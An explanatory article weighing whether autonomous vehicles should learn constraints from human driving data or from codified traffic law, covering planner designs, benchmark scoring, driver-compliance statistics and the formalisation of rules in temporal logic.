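# Should autonomous vehicles learn their constraints from real drivers or from codified rules?

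## What a driving constraint is and where it can come from

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Its goal is to reach a destination, and a constraint is a limit on how it may get there, such as having to stop at red lights or keep off the pavement. Human drivers learn their constraints first from the written law, which they study for a test, and then from years among other drivers, who follow some of that law closely and the rest loosely. Developers of autonomous vehicles can draw on the same two sources. Where the two disagree, developers have to choose one or find a way to combine them.

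Under California's *Vehicle Code section 22450*, a driver who approaches a stop sign "shall stop" at the limit line, or before the crosswalk if there is no line, or at the edge of the intersecting road if there is neither. The section makes no exception for an empty junction. In Britain, rule 171 of *The Official Highway Code* likewise requires that drivers at a stop sign "MUST stop behind the line". Yet many drivers who reach an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, late at night with nobody else in sight slow down, look both ways and roll through.

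A car that follows the written rule stops fully at the line every time. A car that learns its constraints from recorded driving does roughly what the recorded drivers did, so if they rolled through clear junctions, it does too. In that case it has learned a different constraint, something like "do not enter while another vehicle is close". A car can also combine the two sources, and its behavior then depends on how they are combined. One design might take the full stop from the statute and use driving data only to decide how long to wait and who goes first when a second car arrives. Another might rank the full stop below avoiding a crash, so the car skips the stop if braking would get it hit from behind.

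### How a vehicle chooses a manoeuvre

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and the vehicle locates itself on a map. A perception module then finds and labels the objects around it. A prediction module forecasts where the moving objects will be over the next several seconds. A planning module then produces a path and a speed, and a control layer turns those into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

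Constraints are used mainly in planning. Many planners generate candidate trajectories (a trajectory is a path plus the timing along it) and then choose one. For example, PDM-Closed, a planner from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), selects the centre line of a lane, forecasts the surrounding traffic and generates candidates with target speeds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit. It then simulates and scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

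This planner applies the speed limit before scoring begins, by generating only candidates that aim at or below the limit. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes SPDM, a later planner of the same family, which also considers neighbouring lanes but leaves out any that run in the opposite direction. This way of enforcing a rule is simple but rigid, because a planner restricted this way cannot use the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry, even when that lane is empty.

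Constraints can also enter at the scoring stage. A scorer may measure how far a candidate is from what a human driver did, how safe it is, or how well it follows traffic rules, which are the examples given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026). The first measure draws on how people drive and the third on written law, and one scorer can use both.

End-to-end systems replace the separate stages with a single neural network that runs from sensor input to a planned path or to steering and acceleration. According to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), almost all of them learn by imitation, meaning that they are trained to reproduce what human drivers did in logged trips. Early versions produced one trajectory, with no alternatives to compare it with. Nobody can locate the stop-sign rule in such a network, and if the car stops at a stop sign, it does so because the drivers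 in the logs did.

Newer end-to-end designs often return to proposing candidates and scoring them. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that generates candidates and then predicts separate scores for aspects such as safety, comfort and progress. A developer can change the relative weights of these scores without retraining the network. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase of training, after imitation, that rewards the system for outcomes that can include legality. So knowing whether a car is "learned" or "rule-based" is not enough to know where its constraints come from, since engineers can train a neural network to obey a statute or write a planner by hand around numbers they measured in traffic.

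### Constraints, objectives and the price of breaking a rule

An objective is something the planner tries to increase or reduce. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a planning objective function that combines distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and collision risk to find the trajectory that scores best overall. If risk is only one term in a sum, a large enough improvement in the other terms can offset some of it. A constraint is meant to prevent that trade-off. The Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road in England, Scotland and Wales, treats the speed limit as a constraint on human drivers. Its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* describe the limit as "the absolute maximum" and tell drivers not to treat it as a target.

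A widely used research benchmark, NAVSIM, has the distinction built into its arithmetic. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, score a trajectory in its second version as follows:

score = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the quality terms)

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running traffic lights. The quality terms are progress and time to collision, with a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two measures of comfort, with a weight of 2 each. A candidate that makes 60 per cent of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16, or 0.875. One that makes full progress but fails both comfort tests scores 12/16, or 0.75. Gains in progress can therefore offset losses in comfort, and vice versa. Running a red light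 multiplies the score by zero, regardless of progress or comfort. The collision and wrong-direction terms can also take the value one half, so some breaches only halve the score.

None of the nine terms covers stop signs, so a planner tuned only to this score would lose progress by stopping at the empty junction and gain nothing.

Cao and colleagues also waive a penalty when the human driver in the same recorded scene broke the same rule. They wanted to avoid punishing sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, and to allow for labelling errors. The waiver gives a written rule an exception based on what human drivers do. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, traced the waiver beyond the benchmark into the labels from which some planners learn.

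A hard constraint rules out any candidate that breaks it. If every candidate breaks one, a planner with only hard constraints has nothing left to choose from. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) therefore do without forbidden outcomes. They define a rule as a function that assigns each possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. For a limit of 45 km/h, the crudest version assigns 0 to a car that stays below the limit and 1 to a car that does not. A second version counts the time spent above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by the greatest excess speed.

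The choice of measure can change which of two cars appears to comply better with a speed limit. On a road with a 45 km/h limit, one car might spend four seconds over the limit and peak at 50 km/h, while another spends two seconds over it and peaks at 60. If we record only whether each car broke the limit, they rate the same. The second car does better by time over the limit (2 seconds against 4), but the first does better by time multiplied by peak excess (20 against 30). The statute doesn't specify which of these measures an engineer should use.

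Censi and colleagues then order the rules by priority to form a rulebook. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding a collision ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. Priority is stricter than weighting because no amount of good lane keeping can make up for a worse collision. The rules may come from traffic law, ethics or common sense, and engineers can write the violation measure by hand or learn it from data.

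### What written rules look like

Written law means traffic statutes, regulations and signs, together with the parts of official codes, such as the Highway Code, that interpret them. Some rules are numerical. Rule 124 of the Highway Code sets a general limit of 30 mph, or 20 mph in Wales, on roads with street lights, which a computer can compare with the car's speed many times a second. Other rules are definite but have exceptions. Rule 129 forbids drivers to cross double white lines where the nearer one is solid, except to reach a side road or adjoining premises, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle going at 10 mph or less. To follow this rule, a car has to recognise a horse and estimate its speed.

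Other rules are standards, which name a quality and leave the driver to judge it. Rule 144 forbids driving "without due care and attention". No sensor measures due care, so somebody has to turn it into measurable quantities before a machine can apply the rule. Rule 126, on safe distance, is less vague. Drivers should leave enough space to pull up safely if the vehicle in front suddenly slows, and the rule gives some figures for the gap. It should be at least two seconds on high-speed roads (about 62 metres at 70 mph), at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. But the rule doesn't specify how wet a road must be before the minimum gap doubles.

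A rule's legal force does not depend on how precise it is. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements, and a driver who disobeys them commits an offence. Breaking a "should" rule does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may use the breach as evidence to decide who is liable. The Code uses "MUST" for the vague duty of due care but only "should" for the precise two-second gap. A developer who coded only the binding rules would therefore have to include due care, with no number attached, and could leave out the figure that helps show what due care requires.

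### What recorded driving looks like

Constraints can also come from naturalistic driving data instead of written rules. These data are recordings of ordinary traffic in which nobody tells the drivers what to do. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven such datasets and describes how researchers collect them. Six come from sensors on board a vehicle, which measure that vehicle's own motion accurately but detect distant traffic poorly. Each of the six contains hundreds of hours, and the largest contains 1,667. Drones and elevated cameras track everyone on a stretch of road from above, including vehicles that a car in the traffic could not detect. Flight regulations, weather and light restrict their use, and the four drone datasets contain between 10 and 66 hours. Car makers with large fleets also gather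 their own recordings while customers drive.

The recordings are mostly lists of positions over time, and researchers calculate the rest. Kurenkov and colleagues compute a vehicle's speed by dividing its change of position between frames by the time between them. At ten frames a second, a ten-centimetre error in one position shifts the computed speed by 1 metre per second, about the pace of a slow walk, which is enough to make a stationary car appear to roll through a stop sign. The recordings also show only what drivers did, so researchers have to infer whether drivers thought an action was forbidden, permitted or merely unlikely to result in a fine.

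### Who counts as the driver

The same manoeuvre can have different legal consequences depending on who is in charge of the car. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the standard levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. SAE calls this partial driving automation, though most people call it driver assistance. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system.

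The levels depend on the role the design gives the human, whatever the human does, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Britain assigns responsibility in a similar way. Under the Highway Code, people using assisted driving features remain responsible at all times. Someone in a vehicle the government has listed as self-driving is not responsible for how it drives while the function is properly on, but must be ready to take over when prompted.

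A system's apparent capability is therefore a poor guide to its level of automation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as able to carry out the whole driving task to a chosen destination while a driver watches throughout and stays responsible. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, without a supervising driver. If the Tesla rolls through the empty junction, the person at the wheel could have braked and a police officer knows whom to ticket, but if the robotaxi does so, the decision was Waymo's.

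### Three positions

Some people argue that an automated vehicle should take its constraints from codified rules, which are limits written down in legal text or in a formal language that a computer can check. Where the law is vague or outdated, they would rather make it precise than let the car copy drivers.

The opposing view is that the constraints should be learned from real drivers, because competent drivers know a good deal about avoiding danger that no statute contains. Its supporters would infer the constraints from large numbers of recordings, after filtering out bad driving.

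Hybrid approaches take some constraints, priorities or numerical values from written rules and others from driving data or human judgements. Censi and colleagues suggest a version in which safety rules keep the highest priority and the car uses local driving to learn values such as its clearance from an obstacle.

Part of the disagreement is over whether a rolling stop is a small danger that people have got used to or a sensible reading of a rule that was too blunt. Alain Kornhauser, who directs the transportation program at Princeton, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that a stop sign is there to give people the chance to look both ways, and that a car with all-round sensors can detect within a twentieth of a second whether anything is coming. He also complained that traffic laws come with a "wink", and asked why a limit of 55 mph isn't written as 64 if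 everyone knows it allows another 9. Under this approach, legislators would bring the law into line with practice, and the car could simply obey it.

The other questions are more practical. Would a car that follows the law exactly hurt fewer people than one that drives like the human drivers it will share the road with for years? If a company trains a car on drivers who break a rule and the car then breaks it too, who is responsible? Passengers may want something different from the people crossing in front of the car, and it is far from obvious whether legislators, regulators or manufacturers should set the constraints, or whether they should come from the accumulated habits of drivers.

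## How far human driving departs from the written law

Whether a car copies drivers or follows the statute matters more if drivers break the statute often or by a wide margin. Governments have measured speeding for years with good equipment, but counts of rolling stops, close passes and crossed lines are fewer and less precise. Published rates for the same behavior can differ by a factor of ten or more, often because researchers used different denominators.

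### Speeding on open roads

In 2024, 43 per cent of cars on British 30 mph roads exceeded the limit when nothing held them up, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). American drivers speed more. The *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), from the US federal road safety agency NHTSA, measured traffic at about 720 sites in the summer of 2015.

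| Road | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 30 mph roads (cars, 2024) | 43% | 4% |
| Britain, 60 mph single carriageways (cars, 2024) | 9% | 1% |
| Britain, motorways (cars, 2024) | 44% | 7% |
| US, limited-access highways (all vehicles, 2015) | 70.1% | 20.3% |
| US, major arterial roads (all vehicles, 2015) | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| US, minor arterials and collectors (all vehicles, 2015) | 60.3% | 18.6% |

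Most British speeders stay close to the limit. On 30 mph roads, about one in eleven speeders is more than 10 mph over, compared with more than a quarter of speeders on American limited-access highways. At the British department's few counters on 20 mph roads in England, 76 per cent of cars exceeded the limit. Those counters are mainly on through routes, and the department warns that they do not represent the quieter residential streets where most 20 mph limits apply.

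Both agencies report free-flow speeds, meaning the speeds of drivers who are free to choose how fast they go. The Department for Transport measures them away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, and it expects speeding across the whole network to be lower. NHTSA instead counts vehicles more than five seconds behind the one in front. Counting all traffic at the same kinds of site lowers NHTSA's shares over the limit only slightly, to about 68, 56 and 58 per cent.

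In Britain, 34 per cent of articulated lorries broke the speed limit on 30 mph roads and 36 per cent on single carriageways, but only 2 per cent did so on motorways. The law requires heavy lorries to have a device that limits their speed to 56 mph, which probably explains most of that difference.

### Four driving datasets compared

Drivers in the datasets that engineers use to train and test planners seem far more law-abiding. Kurenkov and colleagues, working at Mercedes-Benz and the universities of Lübeck and Freiburg, ran the same checks on four of them. Test cars recorded Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2 with their own sensors, and drones recorded DeepUrban. The researchers cut the recordings into 11-second scenes and flagged an agent, their term for a tracked road user, whenever it crossed one of these thresholds:

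- a speed above 14 m/s, which is about 50 km/h or 31 mph
- acceleration or braking harder than 6 m/s²
- a time to collision under 2 seconds, meaning that two road users would hit each other within that time if they kept to their paths at their current speed and acceleration
- less than 1.5 metres between a vehicle and a pedestrian at a crossing
- less than 1.5 metres to the side between a vehicle and a cyclist
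- any part of the outer tyre over a solid line

The table gives the share of agents flagged. Developers train a model on the larger part of each dataset and check it on the "validation" part.

| Dataset | Agents (millions) | Speed | Acceleration | Time to collision | Pedestrian at crossing | Cyclist | Solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, training | 40.9 | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.16% |
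| Lyft, validation | 4.8 | 4.37% | 9.49% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| nuPlan, training | 12.9 | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.88% |
| nuPlan, validation | 2.4 | 0.84% | 1.02% | 0.00% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1.76% |
| Argoverse 2, training | 8.1 | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.78% |
| Argoverse 2, validation | 1.0 | 6.34% | 11.69% | 0.38% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.79% |
| DeepUrban | 0.9 | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

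On these figures, between 1 and 6 per cent of agents speed, against 43 per cent of cars on British 30 mph roads. The people in the datasets are probably not that much better behaved. One reason for the gap is that the same speed threshold is used everywhere, regardless of the posted limit. A car doing 28 mph past a school with a 20 mph limit is not counted as speeding, while a car doing 40 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit is.

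The traffic is also slow, with median speeds in the four datasets ranging from 5.8 to 7.4 m/s, or roughly 13 to 17 mph. Much of it was probably queuing, turning or pulling away from lights, and so had no chance to speed. The British counters are deliberately placed away from such spots. The researchers' agents also include pedestrians and cyclists, who lower the percentages further if they are included in the totals.

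Sensor noise, by contrast, can inflate the figures. Some vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at almost 100 m/s (360 km/h). About a tenth of agents in Lyft and Argoverse 2 are recorded accelerating or braking beyond 6 m/s², a threshold Kurenkov and colleagues chose because it can cause discomfort or even whiplash. In the drone data, which they found the most precise, the share rounds to zero. Ordinary drivers do not brake that hard in one 11-second clip out of ten, so most of those events are probably tracking errors, and some of the speeding in the same two datasets may be as well. The higher rate of near-collisions in Argoverse 2 is also uncertain, because it is calculated partly from each vehicle's measured acceleration. Differences between the rows therefore do not reliably show which city has better drivers.

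### Degrees of conformity

A different method of counting brings city recordings much closer to the official speed figures. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, used the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities. They scored each vehicle once a second on how nearly it kept a rule, from 0 to 1, and then averaged. For speed the score is

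conformity = the smaller of 1 and (posted limit ÷ actual speed)

A car doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone scores 0.91. The limit comes from the map entry for the nearest lane, so it varies from street to street. The analysis leaves out every vehicle moving at less than 80 per cent of the limit, to exclude parked cars and queues.

The average score was 0.967, and drivers exceeded the limit in a little under 40 per cent of cases, which is close to the British figure for 30 mph roads. Most of city drivers' apparent compliance disappears when researchers use the posted limit and exclude cars that are stuck.

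Almost no scores fell below 0.75. Bogdoll and colleagues take this to mean that drivers usually go no more than 25 per cent over the limit, but by their formula a score of 0.75 corresponds to a speed one third over the limit, such as 40 mph in a 30 mph zone.

For following distance they compared the gap to the vehicle ahead with the distance the car would cover in three seconds:

conformity = actual gap ÷ distance covered in three seconds

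A vehicle with nothing ahead of it within that distance scores 1. The average score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers obeyed the rule strictly, nearly 80 per cent scored 0.75 or more, and hardly any scored below 0.4. So drivers break this rule more often than the speed limit, and by a wider margin.

The three-second gap is the researchers' choice, though, taken from American advice to drivers. The German statute they started from requires only enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A car following two seconds behind another scores 0.67 on their scale, but it would score 1 if measured against the Highway Code's two-second gap.

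### Following distance

The drivers who kept the three-second rule include all those with no vehicle close in front. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) covers only cars following another vehicle. Its data came from a large trial of connected vehicles in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 cars carried a camera that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers extracted 161,009 episodes of following, each longer than 50 seconds and at speeds above 10 m/s.

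On highways the mean time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed, was 1.42 seconds. Three quarters of drivers averaged 1.60 seconds or less, which is shorter than the two seconds the Highway Code recommends for fast roads. On local roads the mean was 2.07 seconds, and about half of drivers averaged less than two seconds. In the shortest 2.5 per cent of their highway headways, drivers came within about 0.44 seconds of the vehicle ahead. When other drivers changed lanes in front of the instrumented cars on highways, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre was 17 metres or less in a tenth of cases.

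Huang and colleagues also estimated free-flow speeds, the speeds people drive on a clear road, from 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers. For each stretch of road, they fitted three overlapping bell curves to the recorded speeds to separate congested from free traffic, and used the fastest curve for the free-flow speed. Free-flow speeds were very close to the posted limit on local roads but well above it on highways, especially where the limit was low, such as 45 mph. In the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard reference for American traffic engineers, free-flow speed is assumed to be 5 mph over the limit, which was too low an estimate for those slower highways.

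### Stop signs and right turns

In many places, drivers break the stop-sign rule more often than they obey it. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* reports that, of more than 2,300 vehicles counted at five junctions, about 24 per cent stopped fully, nearly 71 per cent rolled through and 5.5 per cent did not stop at all. In Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, nearly half of drivers at 37 stop signs treated the sign as a yield sign. That figure may be higher than the statewide rate, because Bicycle Colorado is a campaign group, its partner supplies cameras for traffic enforcement, and they chose locations where residents had raised safety concerns.

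Averages like these leave out the circumstance that matters most, which is whether there is cross traffic. In counts made in Quebec between 1979 and 1985, 59 to 78 per cent of drivers stopped fully when there was cross traffic and only 12 to 33 per cent when there was none. At two crossroads in Michigan, researchers used a drone to film 62 vehicles that met no cross traffic, and most of the drivers slowed without stopping. At one of the stop signs, a raised lawn hid vehicles approaching from the right. Drivers there had the best view about 30 feet beyond the sign, and on average they reached their lowest speed 29 feet beyond it. They seem to have been following a rule that is not in the statute, which is to slow down most where the view is best.

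To copy or predict rolling stops, engineers need to know how drivers make them as well as how often. For *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues had people drive set routes in Los Angeles in test cars fitted for an eye-tracking study. They measured how hard the drivers braked, how slow they got, how long they stayed slow and how they pulled away. Many drivers made rolling stops, known locally as "California rolls", even though they were taking part in an experiment. The researchers propose building such measurements into automated vehicles, partly so that the vehicles don't surprise human drivers behind them by stopping more completely than most people do.

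*Revealing Right-Turn Behavior of Human Drivers as a Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tavassoli, King and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to right turns at traffic lights and at junctions with no signs or signals. It also includes how fast the car rotates through the turn, which affects how smooth the ride feels.

In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after a full stop. Observers watched more than 67,000 drivers at 110 intersections in Washington, Detroit, Dallas and Austin and found that 56.9 per cent did not make that stop where the turn was legal. Where signs prohibited the turn, 20 per cent of drivers who had the opportunity to turn on red did so. They made up only 3.7 per cent of all right-turning drivers at those signs, because most arrived on a green light or behind another car and couldn't have broken the rule.

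### Cyclists, pedestrians and solid lines

The dataset comparison has the same problem of opportunity. Most agents never come near a cyclist, so Kurenkov and colleagues flagged at most 0.04 per cent of agents for coming too close to one. Among vehicles within five metres of a cyclist, the median sideways distance was between 1.7 and 2.1 metres, and in every dataset except Lyft at least a quarter of the distances were below 1.5 metres.

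Even that figure isn't quite a rate of lawbreaking. German law requires 1.5 metres when a driver overtakes a cyclist in town, but the researchers measured the distance at every moment, presumably including when both were waiting at a light. They also applied the German figure to recordings made mostly in American cities, where a closer pass may have been legal.

For pedestrians, distance is a weak test of whether a driver gave way. A driver who passes three metres from a person waiting at a crossing does not breach any threshold in the dataset comparison. Experiments with staged crossings test the legal duty more closely. Streetsblog California's *Want Drivers to Stop at Crosswalks?* (2023) reports one by the engineering firm Kittelson, in which trained researchers acted as pedestrians. Among drivers travelling at 30 mph, one in eight yielded, and high-visibility crossings raised that only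 to one in four. The researchers had instructions not to enter the crossing unless the driver stopped, so some drivers who did not yield may have been within the law in places where the duty begins only once a pedestrian has stepped out.

Minnesota requires drivers to yield to people crossing at intersections without signals. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Understanding Factors That Influence Driver Yielding to Pedestrians* (2024) lists driving speed, time of day, lighting and surrounding land use among the factors that appear to influence whether drivers yield.

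Solid lines are the hardest case to judge. Kurenkov and colleagues found between 0.04 and 1.76 per cent of agents over a line, by a median of only 11 to 24 centimetres. An error in a car's estimated size or angle could produce a crossing that small, and the researchers attribute some impossible Lyft cases, more than three metres over, to such errors. Their check also ignores legal exceptions, such as the one in the Highway Code for passing a stationary vehicle.

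### Habit, error and recklessness

A developer who wants to learn from drivers needs to know which of these departures are customs and which are mistakes. Customs are departures that are common among drivers, predictable from the circumstances and mostly tolerated by police. Speeding by a few miles an hour fits this definition well. On British 30 mph roads, the share of cars over the limit rises from 42 per cent by day to 56 per cent at night, when there is less traffic. Traffic engineers plan for this speeding.

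Police tolerate less speeding than drivers may think. In the United Kingdom, 1.84 million people attended a speed awareness course in 2024, an option for drivers caught committing lower-level offences. Police tolerance also changes over time. Bicycle Colorado cites an analysis in which filings under the state's main traffic penalty statute fell by 54 per cent between 2018 and 2024.

Some drivers break the speed limit by so much that nobody would want a car to imitate them. Road Safety GB's *Police data reveals extreme speeding on 20mph and 30mph roads* (2026) reports figures that the RAC, a motoring organisation, obtained from police forces. In 33 police areas, officers and cameras detected more than 271,000 drivers at 40 mph or above in 30 mph limits within a year, including one at 114 mph near a primary school. Speed alone is enough to rule out that driver as a model. It is much less clear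 where between 31 and 40 mph customary driving ends, though the scores in the Waymo data also end at roughly 40 mph in a 30 mph zone.

*Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022), from the Iowa transport institute InTrans, uses a large American collection of in-car recordings to sort stops into full, rolling and none. At all-way stops, drivers were 7.6 times more likely to make a full or rolling stop when another driver was on a different approach. Drivers who had approached at 10 mph or more over the speed limit were 1.85 times more likely not to stop at all, and those who repeatedly looked away from the road were also less likely to stop. Driving through without stopping therefore looks more like carelessness or risk-taking than a shared custom, although some drivers who make rolling stops may be distracted too.

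A drone would have recorded the same failures to stop, but not the drivers' glances away from the road. Researchers who have only positions and speeds can work out how common a departure is, how large it is and whether it depends on other traffic, but they cannot observe attention or intention. Frequency is also misleading, because the event that Kurenkov and colleagues flagged most often in Argoverse 2 was violent acceleration, and most of those accelerations probably never happened.

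Even a perfect record of lawful driving does not show the driver's reasons. Feest's *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968) reports observations at Californian stop signs, under the same section 22450 that applies today. Feest distinguished compliance with a rule from conformity to it, but could observe only conformity from the roadside. A driver who stops because a lorry is coming conforms to the sign but might have stopped without it.

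### Variation by place and changes in the law

Driving customs differ even between neighbouring junctions. Bicycle Colorado recorded some kind of violation by 4.2 per cent of 493 vehicles at a junction in Golden and by 85 per cent of 84 vehicles at one in Denver. Local opinion of a sign also seems to matter. In a comparison of two stop signs with no cross traffic, 82 per cent of drivers stopped at the one residents considered appropriate and 37 per cent at the one they considered unnecessary. A model trained in one town may therefore learn habits that drivers in the next town do not share.

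Drivers also adjust when the law changes, but by less than the full amount. In September 2023 Wales cut its default limit on restricted roads, mostly streets in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads and about six million vehicles in each round of measurement. Mean speed at these sites fell from 28.5 mph before the change to 24.5 mph the following winter, and was 25.2 mph in summer 2025.

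The council later restored the 30 mph limit at five sites in Wrexham, and mean speed there rose from 25.5 mph in July 2025 to 27.9 mph in September. Transport for Wales cautions that it has only two weeks of data since that reversal. A vehicle trained on recordings from the 38 sites in summer 2023 would have learned to drive at about 28.5 mph, which was then legal. After the limit fell to 20 mph on 17 September 2023, the vehicle would have been more than 8 mph over it, unless it had also learned from other roads how drivers respond to a 20 mph sign.

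## The case for codified rules

A car that took its speed limits from the statute would have needed one new number and a start date to adapt to the Welsh change. Legislators made the change in public, so other road users could know how fast the car ought to go, and anyone with a record of its speed could check whether it complied. Supporters of codified rules want as many of a car's constraints as possible to work like this.

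Some advocates of codified rules also want people and machines to follow the same text. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) modelled the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program. Under their version of the stop-sign rule, a car that has stopped queries the program, which returns whether the car may enter the junction and explains why in readable sentences. They argue that one code of conduct for everyone is a matter of fairness, and that drivers should be able to understand a nearby car without knowing whether a person is driving it. They tested the system in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions.

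Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, makes the more practical argument that crash statistics accumulate too slowly to show that a car is safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They think the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer, or one in a billion. Showing that from mileage alone would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even then, a car that averages one failure per billion hours has about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. By the same arithmetic, showing that a car matches human drivers takes about 30 million miles, so the argument is strongest for very high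 safety targets and for software that changes often.

With an explicit rule, engineers can try to prove that the car's decisions never break it. If the car kills someone, investigators can look for the rule that failed.

### From a legal sentence to a monitor

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most countries have ratified, requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. Like the Highway Code's "due care", this phrase doesn't specify anything a computer can measure. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) consider it nearly impossible to monitor formally whether a car complies with such vague wording. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, they use software for checking mathematical proofs to make the rules precise.

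In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich suggest that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence of what happened, so they need room to judge. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, which makes more exact rules usable. The researchers turned German motorway law into such rules.

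They first collected the legal sources for each rule. For following distance, these were the Vienna Convention and section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations. For other rules, they also used court decisions and a legal commentary, and they consulted lawyers.

They then rewrote the rule in more definite language that a lawyer could still check. A car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or more of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must restore it within a fixed time, which the researchers set at three seconds.

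The third step was to break the sentence into predicates, which are small statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false at any moment. "In front of", for example, is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. "Keeps safe distance" is true if the gap is larger than

safe distance = v² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c + v × t

where v is the car's speed, b its braking rate and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the distance the car needs to brake to a stop, the second is the distance the vehicle ahead needs, and the third is how far the car travels before it starts to brake.

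Finally, the researchers combined the predicates in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens:

G( in same lane ∧ in front of ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut in ∧ P(¬cut in) ) ⇒ keeps safe distance )

G means "at every moment from now on", O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds" and P means "at the previous moment". The signs ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous moment. Under this rule, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

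A monitor is a program that checks a formula like this against a stream of data. Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s (56 mph) when a van going at the same speed moves into its lane 6 metres ahead. The researchers assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 for the van, which gives a safe distance of 31.25 − 29.76 + 7.5, or about 9 metres. The gap is too short, but the monitor reports no violation for the first three seconds after a cut-in. If the gap has grown to only 7 metres by then, it reports one.

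A monitor can check a recording after the event, or a planner can use the formula to reject a trajectory before the car drives it. Checking while the car is moving is harder, because there is no data yet on what will happen next. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, therefore feed their monitor the car's own decisions as well as its sensor readings. When the car decides to change lanes, the monitor can then check the rules on lane changes and warn the planner.

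### Recorded drivers against the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles against their motorway rules, nearly all of them from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds, and a vehicle that breaks a rule at any moment fails it.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
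| Keep to the maximum speed | 77.92% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these together | 36.56% |

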